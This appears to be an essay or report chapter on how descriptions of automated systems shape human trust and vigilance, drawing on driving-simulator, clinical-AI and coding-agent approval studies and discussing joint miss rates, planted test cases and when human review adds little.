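A guard who reads "this scanner misses many knives" may search more bags, or may forget the warning by the second week. Several experiments have varied what people are told about the same system, and the results conflict. In one, the introduction seems to have determined who crashed, while in another it hardly affected how people used the system.

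### Two introductions to an automated car

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), in *Introduction Matters*, put 40 people in a simulated car for a 17-minute highway drive. The car was "conditionally automated": drivers could do something else while it drove but had to take over when alerted. Some drivers received an introduction meant to raise their trust in the car, and the rest received one meant to lower it. During the drive, the car approached an obstacle it could not handle and alerted the driver to take over. Drivers given the introduction meant to raise trust took over 1,154 milliseconds later on average than the others, long enough to travel nearly 40 metres at 120 km/h. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did.

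Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* (2019), a blog post by a simulation company, gives the collision rate in the trust-raised group as 30%, so each group had 20 drivers. Groups that small leave the size of the effect uncertain. The 95% interval for six collisions among 20 drivers runs from about 12% to 54%, and a group with no collisions could still have a true rate as high as 14%. But a split this uneven would occur in only about 2% of experiments if the introductions made no difference, so some real effect is likely.

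The paper's abstract gives the trust-raised group 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling the car in two situations where taking over was optional, which would mean that the more trusting drivers intervened more. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) summarises the result the other way round. So does Realtime Technologies, which reports that trust-lowered drivers took control 2.5 times as often. The abstract has probably swapped the groups. The sizes of the figures are compatible, because a ratio of odds is larger than a ratio of frequencies. If 62.5% of one group and 25% of the other took over, the frequencies would differ by a factor of 2.5 and the odds by a factor of 5.

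The two introductions differed in more than wording. According to FAAC's *Driver Research*, another company blog post, everyone watched a video, read a description and took a two-minute practice drive. The trust-lowered group's video had an extra scene in which a driver took over for convenience. They read that a take-over was possible at any time, while the trust-raised group read that one was unlikely but possible. Everyone had to take over once in the practice drive, the trust-raised group on an empty road and the trust-lowered group at short notice to avoid a disabled vehicle.

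The trust-lowered drivers, none of whom hit the obstacle, had therefore already rehearsed a very similar situation. Because the experiment changed everything in the introduction at once, the wording may have contributed a lot to the result or almost nothing. The experiment does show that an introduction as a whole, lasting only a few minutes, can affect whether people handle an emergency. The trust-raising version was also mild by the standards of product advertising. It included a warning that the driver might have to take over, which an absolute prevention claim would have left out.

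### Inflated and deflated reliability figures

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, came much closer to isolating the effect of the claim. Their participants did two tasks at once with help from automation that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told one group that it was 90% reliable, another the truth, and a third that it was 60% reliable. They ran the experiment twice, once over two days and once over four.

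At first, each group expected the reliability it had heard about. After the first day, the estimates of people who had heard 90% no longer differed from the true figure. Those who had heard 60% went on underestimating the automation until the end of both experiments. Yet the groups differed little in how they used it, and use generally stayed level or rose with experience, whatever people had heard.

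This is the strongest evidence against worrying about overstatement. The false belief lasted about a day and had little effect on behaviour even during that time. However, "few differences" does not rule out small ones, and even the boldest of the three introductions gave an error rate of one in ten, so the finding may not apply to people who are told that a system never fails.

Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, had found a larger effect on use, at least at first. Younger and older adults ran a simulated warehouse, receiving packages and dispatching trucks with the help of an automated alerting system. Subtle changes in the system's description changed what people expected from it, and people with different expectations depended on it to different degrees. The effect persisted through some failures and some successes, then disappeared as people gained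 experience. By the end, the errors that guided their behaviour were false alarms. That is plausible, because checking a false alarm reveals the error, while a miss produces no signal. Older adults followed and relied on the system more than younger ones, but expectations affected both age groups in a very similar way.

Rogers worked on both studies, and people ended up in the same place in each. At the beginning, however, the warehouse workers acted on their expectations, while the later study's participants mostly did not.

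Descriptions can mislead by leaving things out as well as by inflating a number. In an experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013), which Singer and Jenness summarise, 51 people read about adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a car at a set speed and distance from the vehicle ahead. One group read an accurate description, one read a version that omitted the potential problems, and one read a version that added invented ones. Everybody then made three simulator trips over six weeks. The groups' beliefs about what the system could do differed widely at first but became more accurate in all three.

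Trust did not settle in the same way. It rose in the groups that had read an accurate description or one with invented problems, and fell in the group whose description had left out the real problems. That group trusted the system least after the last trip. A vendor that omits limitations to encourage adoption could end up with users who trust the product less than if it had listed them. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, therefore treats first impressions as lastingly important for learning and trust, even though mistaken beliefs converge with experience.

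### One car with two names

A description can also leave a false impression even when every sentence in it is accurate. Singer and Jenness tested this for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety on a real road, using a Cadillac with Super Cruise, which controls speed and steering on mapped highways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over without notice.

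The researchers hid the Cadillac badges and gave the system two invented names. Half of the 90 drivers learned to use "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limitations, and half learned to use "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what it could do. Within each half, a third of the drivers read a booklet, a third watched a video, and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system. Both versions contained the same basic safety information and nothing false, but in the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

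All but two of the 90 drivers understood that they had to pay attention. But in each of the eight dangerous situations in the study, such as a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive drivers were more confident that the car would avoid a collision. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while using it.

Everyone then drove about 31 miles. AutonoDrive drivers had their hands off the wheel for 88% of the sampled time, compared with 77% for DriveAssist drivers. The gap was wider (81% against 61%) in the first sample, soon after they switched the system on. Hands-off driving was allowed, so these figures measure drivers' confidence rather than error.

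The best test of safety came when the car reached the end of its mapped area and handed back control without warning. The researchers had decided beforehand to count a response within four seconds as prompt, and the name and emphasis made no statistically significant difference by that standard. Only 15 drivers missed the four-second limit, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. Among AutonoDrive drivers, 23% took longer than five seconds, compared with 6% of DriveAssist drivers, but five seconds was not the planned cut-off. A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, and being observed may have kept all the drivers more alert than usual.

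The drive's effect on people's beliefs is more worrying. Afterwards, the two groups differed significantly on only three of the eight collision situations, because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident about five. The AutonoDrive drivers had not become significantly more cautious about any of them, so the narrower gap is not evidence that experience corrected a false impression. The DriveAssist drivers also became more confident about things the car could not do. The share who wrongly thought it would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high rose from 27% before the drive to 62% after it.

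Some false beliefs did not change, as a quiet drive in light traffic gave neither group of drivers a reason to reconsider. After the drive, 84% of DriveAssist drivers correctly answered that the system did not respond to vehicles on either side, compared with 44% of AutonoDrive drivers.

The experiment changed the name, pictures and tone together, so it cannot show the effect of the name alone. Surveys can test the name separately, but they measure only opinions. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Each person heard two of five real product names, with no brand or description, and judged which activities would be safe while using the system. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought taking their hands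 off the wheel would be safe, compared with at most 33% for any other name.

With roughly 800 answers for each name, chance cannot explain that gap. But some people had probably read about Tesla's Autopilot in the news, so they may have been responding to its reputation as well as to the word. The survey also shows that a name can understate what a system permits. Super Cruise, one of the other four, allows hands-off driving, but at most a third of people thought this would be safe. AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring association, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive the car by themselves. There was no plainer name for comparison, so that figure doesn't show how much of the confusion came from the names.

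### Success or failure

People can respond differently to a 90% success rate than to a 10% failure rate, even though the two are equivalent. Psychologists call this a framing effect. If it carried over to safeguards, a vendor could make operators more careful just by stating the miss rate instead of the detection rate.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, looked for the effect in a driving simulator. Their 30 participants each made 16 short trips in a car that was 100%, 75% or 50% reliable, depending on the group. As the car neared an intersection in fog, it suggested going straight or braking, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. Before each trip, a screen described the car's reliability in words. For the 75% reliable car, the description was either a "relatively high chance" of success or a "relatively low chance" of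 failure.

The framing had no significant effect on trust, how quickly people responded, or whether they followed the suggestion. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.47 after the success wording and 3.56 after the failure wording, a small difference that was the opposite of what is usually predicted. By comparison, trust was almost a point higher in the 100% reliable car than in the 50% reliable one.

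This is weak evidence that framing does not matter. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one. Everyone saw both wordings, so some may have noticed that they were equivalent. The task also gave people little reason to care about the description. The three groups followed 100%, 76% and 52% of suggestions, almost exactly the share that were correct, and people made the right choice on 98% of trips. Most of them must have been looking at the road and deciding for themselves. Wording can matter more when checking takes effort, as it does when an engineer has to read a long script.

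### Telling people about an AI model's limits

More recent experiments have tested whether users judge an AI model more accurately when they know its limitations. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 experiment in which 418 people in Britain were shown an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each person rated how much they trusted each of 15 predictions and how accurate they thought it was. The system displayed a cancer score, a score for how dependable that prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it.

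Beforehand, the researchers had divided people into five groups. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw either two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and was also told about a specific weakness, that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal.

Whether the examples were good or bad made no detectable difference. The group that learned about the weakness rated individual predictions differently from the group with no examples, though not on every measure. After the researchers allowed for people's general tendency to trust AI, the groups did not differ in overall trust in the system. People's judgements also did not improve over the 15 cases.

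In the study by Ventura and colleagues, the set of cases people saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust ratings, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases mattered more than the introduction, but they scored each person by the distance between their ratings and how well the system had performed on their set. The choice of set explained about 31% of the variation in that distance for trust. The distance can vary between sets even if the cases change nobody's mind. If everyone had given a rating of 70%, people with a set on which the system was 70% accurate would appear perfectly calibrated, and people with a harder set would appear to trust it too much.

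The participants' experience with the system was also unusual, because the researchers did not tell them which predictions were correct. Someone can use a system many times without learning its error rate if the errors look like successes. The participants also made no decisions with the predictions, so their ratings are evidence about trust, not reliance.

More information about a system does not always help people use it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had people manage uninhabited vehicles with automated advice. Showing them the automation's confidence in its advice did not make them better at judging when to accept the advice, but making the automation more transparent did. A vendor that adds a confidence score to every output should therefore test whether operators use it before counting it as a safeguard.

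### How often the system fails

One way to reconcile these findings is that experience corrects an overstated claim only where failures are frequent. If a system is 75% reliable and its failures are independent, the chance of ten uses without a failure is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so nearly everyone will see a failure on the first day. At 99.9% reliability, the chance of 500 uses without a failure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so most people could use the system for weeks without seeing anything that contradicts a claim of perfection.

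The same difference appears when the claim is merely too high. Few operators keep records, but suppose one records every success and failure, and stops when the record favours the true reliability over the advertised one by 20 to 1. This takes about 32 uses on average for a 75% reliable system advertised as 90% reliable, and about 2,100 for a 99.9% reliable system advertised as 99.99%.

| Experiment | Failures people could see | Effect of the introduction | Does it fit? |
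|---|---|---|---|
| Barg-Walkow and Rogers, reliability overstated | Frequent | The false belief faded after a day | Yes |
| Barg-Walkow and Rogers, reliability understated | Frequent | The false belief lasted | No |
| Mayer and colleagues | Repeated | The effect on use disappeared with experience | Yes |
| Singer and Jenness | One unexpected handover | False beliefs about capability persisted | Yes |
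| Körber and colleagues | No collision threat before the critical one, except in one group's practice drive | Large difference in collisions | Yes |
| Ventura and colleagues | None confirmed | Judgements did not improve with experience | Yes, if only visible failures count |

When failures are rare, operators can keep believing a false claim about a system, and they can also forget an accurate warning. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, trained 15 people to use adaptive cruise control and had them drive the same route ten times over two months. Singer and Jenness report that limitations the drivers had learned about but never encountered tended to drop out of their understanding of the system.

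The lasting effect of understatement is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that each use gives people less evidence against a figure that is too low than against one that is too high. The record keeper would need about 60 uses to tell 75% reliability from an advertised 60%, roughly twice as many as for an advertised 90%. That would slow the correction, but it probably doesn't explain why the belief lasted four days. People who expect many errors may also pay more attention to the ones they see, so each failure would seem to confirm what they had heard.

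The frequency of failures also cannot explain why Barg-Walkow and Rogers found so little difference in use while the groups still held different beliefs about reliability. A better explanation is that a belief changes behaviour only when it changes whether checking seems worth the effort. A busy person who would accept the automation's help at 60% reliability would also accept it at 90%. By the same reasoning, an absolute claim should have a larger effect than an inflated percentage, because someone who believes it has no reason to check, however little effort that takes. This prediction still needs to be tested by telling operators that the system never fails.

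The experiments differ in more than how often the system failed. Some involved cars and others screen tasks, and a mistake could mean a simulated crash or a few lost points. A direct test would use a single task and vary both the system's true reliability and how honestly the introduction describes it. It would also have to be long, since a participant with a 99.9% reliable system would need thousands of trials to see more than a few failures.

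The frequency argument has not been tested, but it is a reasonable hypothesis with one clear exception. It suggests that the laboratory finding that an inflated figure did little harm applies least to the products people rely on most. A coding safeguard that lets one dangerous command through in 9,000 commands is much closer to the 99.9% case than to automation that is wrong a quarter of the time.

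### Choosing an introduction

Whoever introduces a new system can state its reliability in numbers or in words. The participants who were told 90%, 75% or 60% began with matching expectations, so people do take in a percentage. A phrase such as "relatively high chance" leaves them to supply their own figure. None of these experiments compared numbers with words directly, but a number also has the advantage that later evidence can contradict it.

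The reliability figure given to operators should be the measured one. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that low expectations persist but do not much change how people use the system. An employer who quoted a lower figure to keep staff alert would therefore gain little extra checking, and the staff would continue to undervalue a good tool.

An introduction also includes everything presented with the number. The AutonoDrive materials contained the right warnings, so a lawyer who checked only the text would have approved them. Whoever reviews a safety claim should also watch the training video with the sound on, look at what the people in the photographs are doing, and find out what buyers hear in person. Singer and Jenness cite interviews with car salespeople for six brands in the Boston area, many of whom gave inadequate or inaccurate accounts of safety-critical systems.

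Examples of failures seem to need some explanation to be useful. Examples alone did not improve judgements of the skin cancer system, but describing a particular weakness had at least some effect. IIHS found something similar when 80 volunteers watched videos of a Mercedes dashboard. A brief orientation helped many of them notice when the car had stopped steering, but they often could not explain why. A driver who knows that faded lane markings caused the lapse can anticipate the next one instead of waiting for the dashboard icon to change.

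Supervised practice with faults produced the most striking result, a difference between six collisions and none, although wording may account for part of that. Practice without faults may have the opposite effect. In Singer and Jenness's study, drivers who rode along on a smooth demonstration rated it highly, then kept their feet away from the pedals for 79% of the sampled drive, compared with 49% for drivers who had watched the video. They were also the least likely to respond promptly when the car handed back control. Trainees' ratings are therefore a poor guide to which kind of training works.

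A school could apply this by having each guard watch a colleague carry a test knife through the scanner without setting it off. A software company could give engineers a copy of the database and have them run a script that its classifier is known to miss, so that they see the data disappear. The trainer should choose faults that the system is known to miss, because a random selection might include none in a short session. But trainees will then see far more failures than they would in normal use. Unless the trainer also tells them the true miss rate, the exercise may leave them underestimating the system long afterwards, just as a false figure would.

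One introductory session is unlikely to be enough. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found that drivers' trust dropped right after an automation failure and then recovered completely. In the two-month cruise control study, learning and trust had settled by the fifth drive, after about three and a half hours at the wheel. A refresher soon after that point, when people have formed their own view of the system, could remind them of limitations they have not yet encountered.

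## Keeping operators checking after long success

A refresher helps people who have forgotten a system's limits, but others stop checking even though they remember the limits. In the laboratory, this can happen in less than half an hour.

### Monitoring steady automation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They had to catch any faults the automation missed. The automation caught a constant share of faults for some people, and alternated every ten minutes between a low share and a high one for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were catching far fewer of the missed faults than people with variable automation.

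Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail for 24 people in the same simulator. The automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block at its high setting and 9 at its low one. After the fourth block, people with variable automation were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never reached the variable group's level.

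The researchers told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, so nobody had exaggerated what it could do. They also told people to focus on the two manual tasks, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. In the 1993 experiments, people who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was.

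Within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes did no better than those whose automation missed two. The groups were small, so the study may have missed a real difference. Still, frequent failures may correct a false belief about a system without making anyone watch it more closely.

### Omission and commission errors

To find out how much automation itself reduces vigilance, researchers need a group that works without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes such an experiment, which she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights containing 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six times. The students knew that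 the aid could fail and that their instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on their screens.

An inflated belief in the aid's reliability cannot explain this, because the students thought that the aid announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still relied on it to monitor for them. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

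The aid was still worth having. Students who used it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. An airline that removed such an aid to prevent errors of omission would have increased errors overall.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot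 show how much that early success contributed to their later errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in the summer of 2025, asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI output. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the rest scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Both groups could use ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether a sometimes faulty assistant is worse than none.

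Checking the evidence a system cites may not protect people from its errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then see a model's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and a doctor had been right, doctors who found no support in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who found some support kept theirs in only 8 of 23, even though they had done the checking that a vendor would ask of them. The questions with convincing sources may also have been harder, which could explain part of the difference.

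Other experts have been better at resisting a system's errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% for clear-cut automation bias among pathologists, who were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether it was right or wrong. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists usually noticed the model's invented details and made fewer errors with its help. They reported clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of its answers, which excludes any they overlooked.

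### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 study, which reported the 89% detection rate for auto mode, also measured how well people do the same job. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who approved or rejected a coding agent's commands one at a time. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

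Anthropic reports that the testers stopped 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), while its automatic check stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic sells the product and used the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. An engineer guarding live data might well stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they did not know which behaviour mattered. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between long and short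 sessions.

Anthropic's customers approve 97% of prompts in real use, which the company reads as a sign of reflexive clicking. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

### The joint miss rate

A hazard causes harm only if it gets past both the system and the operator:

total miss rate = system's miss rate × operator's miss rate on what the system missed.

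The qualifier "on what the system missed" matters. Anthropic's figures show why, because the system and the testers judged the same commands.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, or about 5%. Together, the testers and the check missed 110 out of 1,053, or 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the check alone. If the two had worked independently, the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% would have led them to catch about 16 of the 116, for a joint miss rate of 9.5%. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The commands that were hard for the automatic check were apparently hard for people too, so a vendor who advertises "two independent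 layers of protection" needs evidence that the layers are independent.

The 10.4% figure is calculated from separate results, because no tester worked alongside the automatic check. People may review a command even less carefully when they know a system has already approved it.

An overstated claim causes harm through the second factor in the formula. Suppose a vendor cuts a safeguard's miss rate from 9.5% to 5%, and operators have been catching half of what it misses.

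| Situation | System's miss rate | Operators' miss rate on the rest | Total miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, attentive operators | 9.5% | 50% | 4.75% |
| New version, attentive operators | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| New version, inattentive operators | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |
| Much better version, inattentive operators | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |

If operators stay as attentive as before, the improvement cuts the total share of hazards missed from 4.75% to 2.5%. If the vendor announces that the new version "prevents" the hazard, and operators who believe this catch only 5% of its misses, the total stays at 4.75%. That is still far lower than with no safeguard, when operators would miss at least half of the hazards.

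A system with a low enough miss rate can outperform a worse one even when its operators are inattentive. If the system misses 2% of cases, the combined miss rate with inattentive operators is 1.9%, lower than the 2.5% that attentive operators achieve with a system that misses 5%. The break-even point is a system miss rate of about 2.6%. An employer choosing between two products should therefore ask for each system's miss rate, and its upper bound, before comparing how alert each product keeps staff.

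### Reminders and a second person

The easiest remedy is to tell people to check. A second experiment in Skitka's report tested this with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they had to, and others learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

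None of this changed how many unannounced events they missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Students taught about the two kinds of error did follow fewer of the six wrong instructions, 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The order to verify and the on-screen prompt made no significant difference. Neither did the second person, although the experimenters had also given that person multiplication problems to do.

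An assurance case that counts "the operator must review every output" as a safeguard needs evidence that operators actually review every output. If it also counts on a second reviewer, it needs the same evidence for that person, especially if they have another job to do at the same time.

### Planted test cases

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage, and the screener finds out after responding whether the weapon was real. Screeners who might otherwise go months without seeing a gun then have something to find on most shifts.

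For any safeguard that rarely misses, planting imitations of dangerous commands or other failures gives operators many more chances to catch something. If a coding safeguard lets through one dangerous command in 9,000, and an employer plants one imitation in every 100 commands, the engineer gets about 90 extra chances for each real miss. The employer can also use the planted commands to measure the operator's miss rate, which is an input to the joint formula.

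Planted dangers measure the staff's contribution accurately only if they resemble the dangers the system misses. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automatic check also stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. An employer who planted obvious dangers would have overestimated the staff's contribution about threefold. Collecting the system's known misses and planting those is a better method.

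The evidence that planting keeps people alert is indirect. People watched automation more closely when its reliability varied than when it was constant, and drivers who had practised a short-notice take-over did not crash in the simulator. Anthropic planted one command per tester, which was enough to measure vigilance but not to show whether regular planting would raise it. An employer could test this by planting commands often for one team and rarely for another, then comparing how many of a final set each team catches.

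Planted imitations of hazardous commands take time to review, and staff who have seen 90 drills may assume that a real hazard is another drill. Each planted command must also do nothing if someone approves it.

Another way to break up steady automation is to hand the task back to the operator from time to time. In an experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, people alternated between manual and automated control in ten-minute blocks. Their performance did not suffer when they returned to manual control. However, the researchers did not test whether these people became better at catching the automation's failures.

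### Judging before seeing the answer

People could also commit to a judgement before they see the system's. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends such "cognitive forcing", along with small obstacles that slow people down at critical moments, but does not estimate how much either would help.

The medical evidence on committing to an answer first is mixed. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, all the doctors wrote down an answer first, but they still abandoned a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. The pathologists stuck to their first assessments more firmly, but that also made them reject good suggestions. Committing early can make people more stubborn without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

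Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if clinicians see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. The trial involved 70 clinicians. According to a summary by *AI Consilium* (2026), both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. AI advice can therefore help even when the doctor doesn't go first, but this finding does not show which order guards better against wrong advice.

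Forced judgement has a clear advantage over a "Verify" label because it produces a record. An engineer who must write down which tables a command will change cannot approve it by reflex, and a manager can later compare the answer with what the command did. This takes too long for every command, so it suits the few that could do serious damage.

### Fewer and weightier approvals

Each unnecessary prompt uses up attention that operators may need for a later one. The decline in Anthropic's study suggests this, as does the finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Both are reasons to ask operators rarely, about something important, when they can stop other work.

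Anthropic's usage data are weaker evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans its agent submits for approval, but only 3% of requests to run a single command. They may read plans more closely because plans arrive less often and matter more. But the gap does not measure how carefully users check, because they can also reject a plan when they prefer a different design, and most single commands deserve approval.

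Frequent prompts also lead operators to remove them. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A vendor therefore cannot assume that a person approves every command.

A company could ask engineers to approve only changes to live data, perhaps five a day instead of 300. That matches Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Nobody has measured how many dangerous commands people would catch this way, and planting some would be a good way to find out.

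### Removing a check that adds nothing

At the rates in Anthropic's study, having people review every command in addition to the automatic check would stop one more out of about every 176 dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, people would have to review about 176,000 commands to stop one more dangerous one, which would take about 244 hours at five seconds each. Spending those hours on better backups or narrower permissions would probably prevent more harm.

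Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model rather than a person to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the controlled result, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

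Human checks have often added little in medicine as well. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, reported in Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone.

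A human check can be worth keeping even if it adds little on average. The cardiologists did catch most of their model's fabrications. A software engineer may be poor at spotting dangerous commands in general but still be the only person who knows that a database labelled "test" holds live customer records. The joint miss rate also counts every command equally, so six extra catches would be worth a great deal if they were the six worst commands. Before removing a human check, a company should look at which hazards people caught and how much damage each would have done.

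Once human review is gone, the system's miss rate is the total miss rate, and safety claims must no longer rely on that review. If the company still publishes a page stating that "a person remains in control", it is claiming a protection that it has measured and found almost worthless.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of overreliance is how often people agree with wrong output, but some of them would have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, accounted for this by running the AI unseen in half of the conditions. Thirteen family doctors handled 260 simulated consultations. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestions 56% of the time if the doctor could see them and 39% of the time if not. Only the 17-point difference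 can be due to reliance, and it was not statistically significant. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool.

Recording people's answers before and after they see the output separates the two cases more directly. Chanda and colleagues use two measures from Schemmer and colleagues: the share of cases in which a person who was wrong adopts correct advice, and the share in which a person who was right resists wrong advice. Ideally both would be 100%. The dermatology doctors scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they used some judgement about when to follow the model, but they made the wrong choice about a third of the time on each measure.

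Suppose a company plants 100 dangerous commands among those its engineers review. For each one, an engineer makes a first decision, sees the system's verdict, and then makes a final decision.

| System's verdict | Engineer's first decision | Commands | Stopped in the end | Allowed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" (wrong) | Stop | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| "Safe" (wrong) | Allow | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| "Dangerous" (right) | Stop | 50 | 50 | 0 |
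| "Dangerous" (right) | Allow | 40 | 37 | 3 |

The engineers accepted 8 of the 10 wrong verdicts (80%) and rejected 3 of the 90 right ones (3%). Reliance on the system caused only four of the eight wrong acceptances. In the other four, the engineer would have allowed the command anyway, so those cases need better training or better information about the command. When the system's advice differed from their own judgment, the engineers resisted wrong advice in 2 of 6 cases and adopted right advice in 37 of 40.

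The system alone would have missed 10 commands and the engineers alone 44. Together they missed 11, one more than the system, because the engineers overruled three correct warnings. The joint formula assumes that operators can only add to what the system stops. Where they can also cancel a warning, the total needs a second term:

10% × 80% + 90% × 3.3% = 11%.

Before the exercise, the company should also ask the engineers how many of 100 dangerous commands they think the system misses. If they say 2 and the measured figure is 10, someone has oversold the system, and a corrected claim may help. If they say 10 and still accept 80% of the wrong verdicts, the claim is not the problem, and the company should look at workload and the number of prompts. Skitka's students were in the second position. So were the doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most of whom gave extra doses of a drug to patients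 whom an AI had wrongly classified as especially responsive to it. Their beliefs about the AI's reliability made no detectable difference.

Ten system misses are too few for a firm conclusion, since the 95% interval for a rate of 8 out of 10 is about 44% to 97%. With 100 known misses and the same 80% rate, the interval would be about 71% to 87%. Asking engineers for a first decision may also make them more careful than usual, so the company should check some planted commands under normal conditions too.

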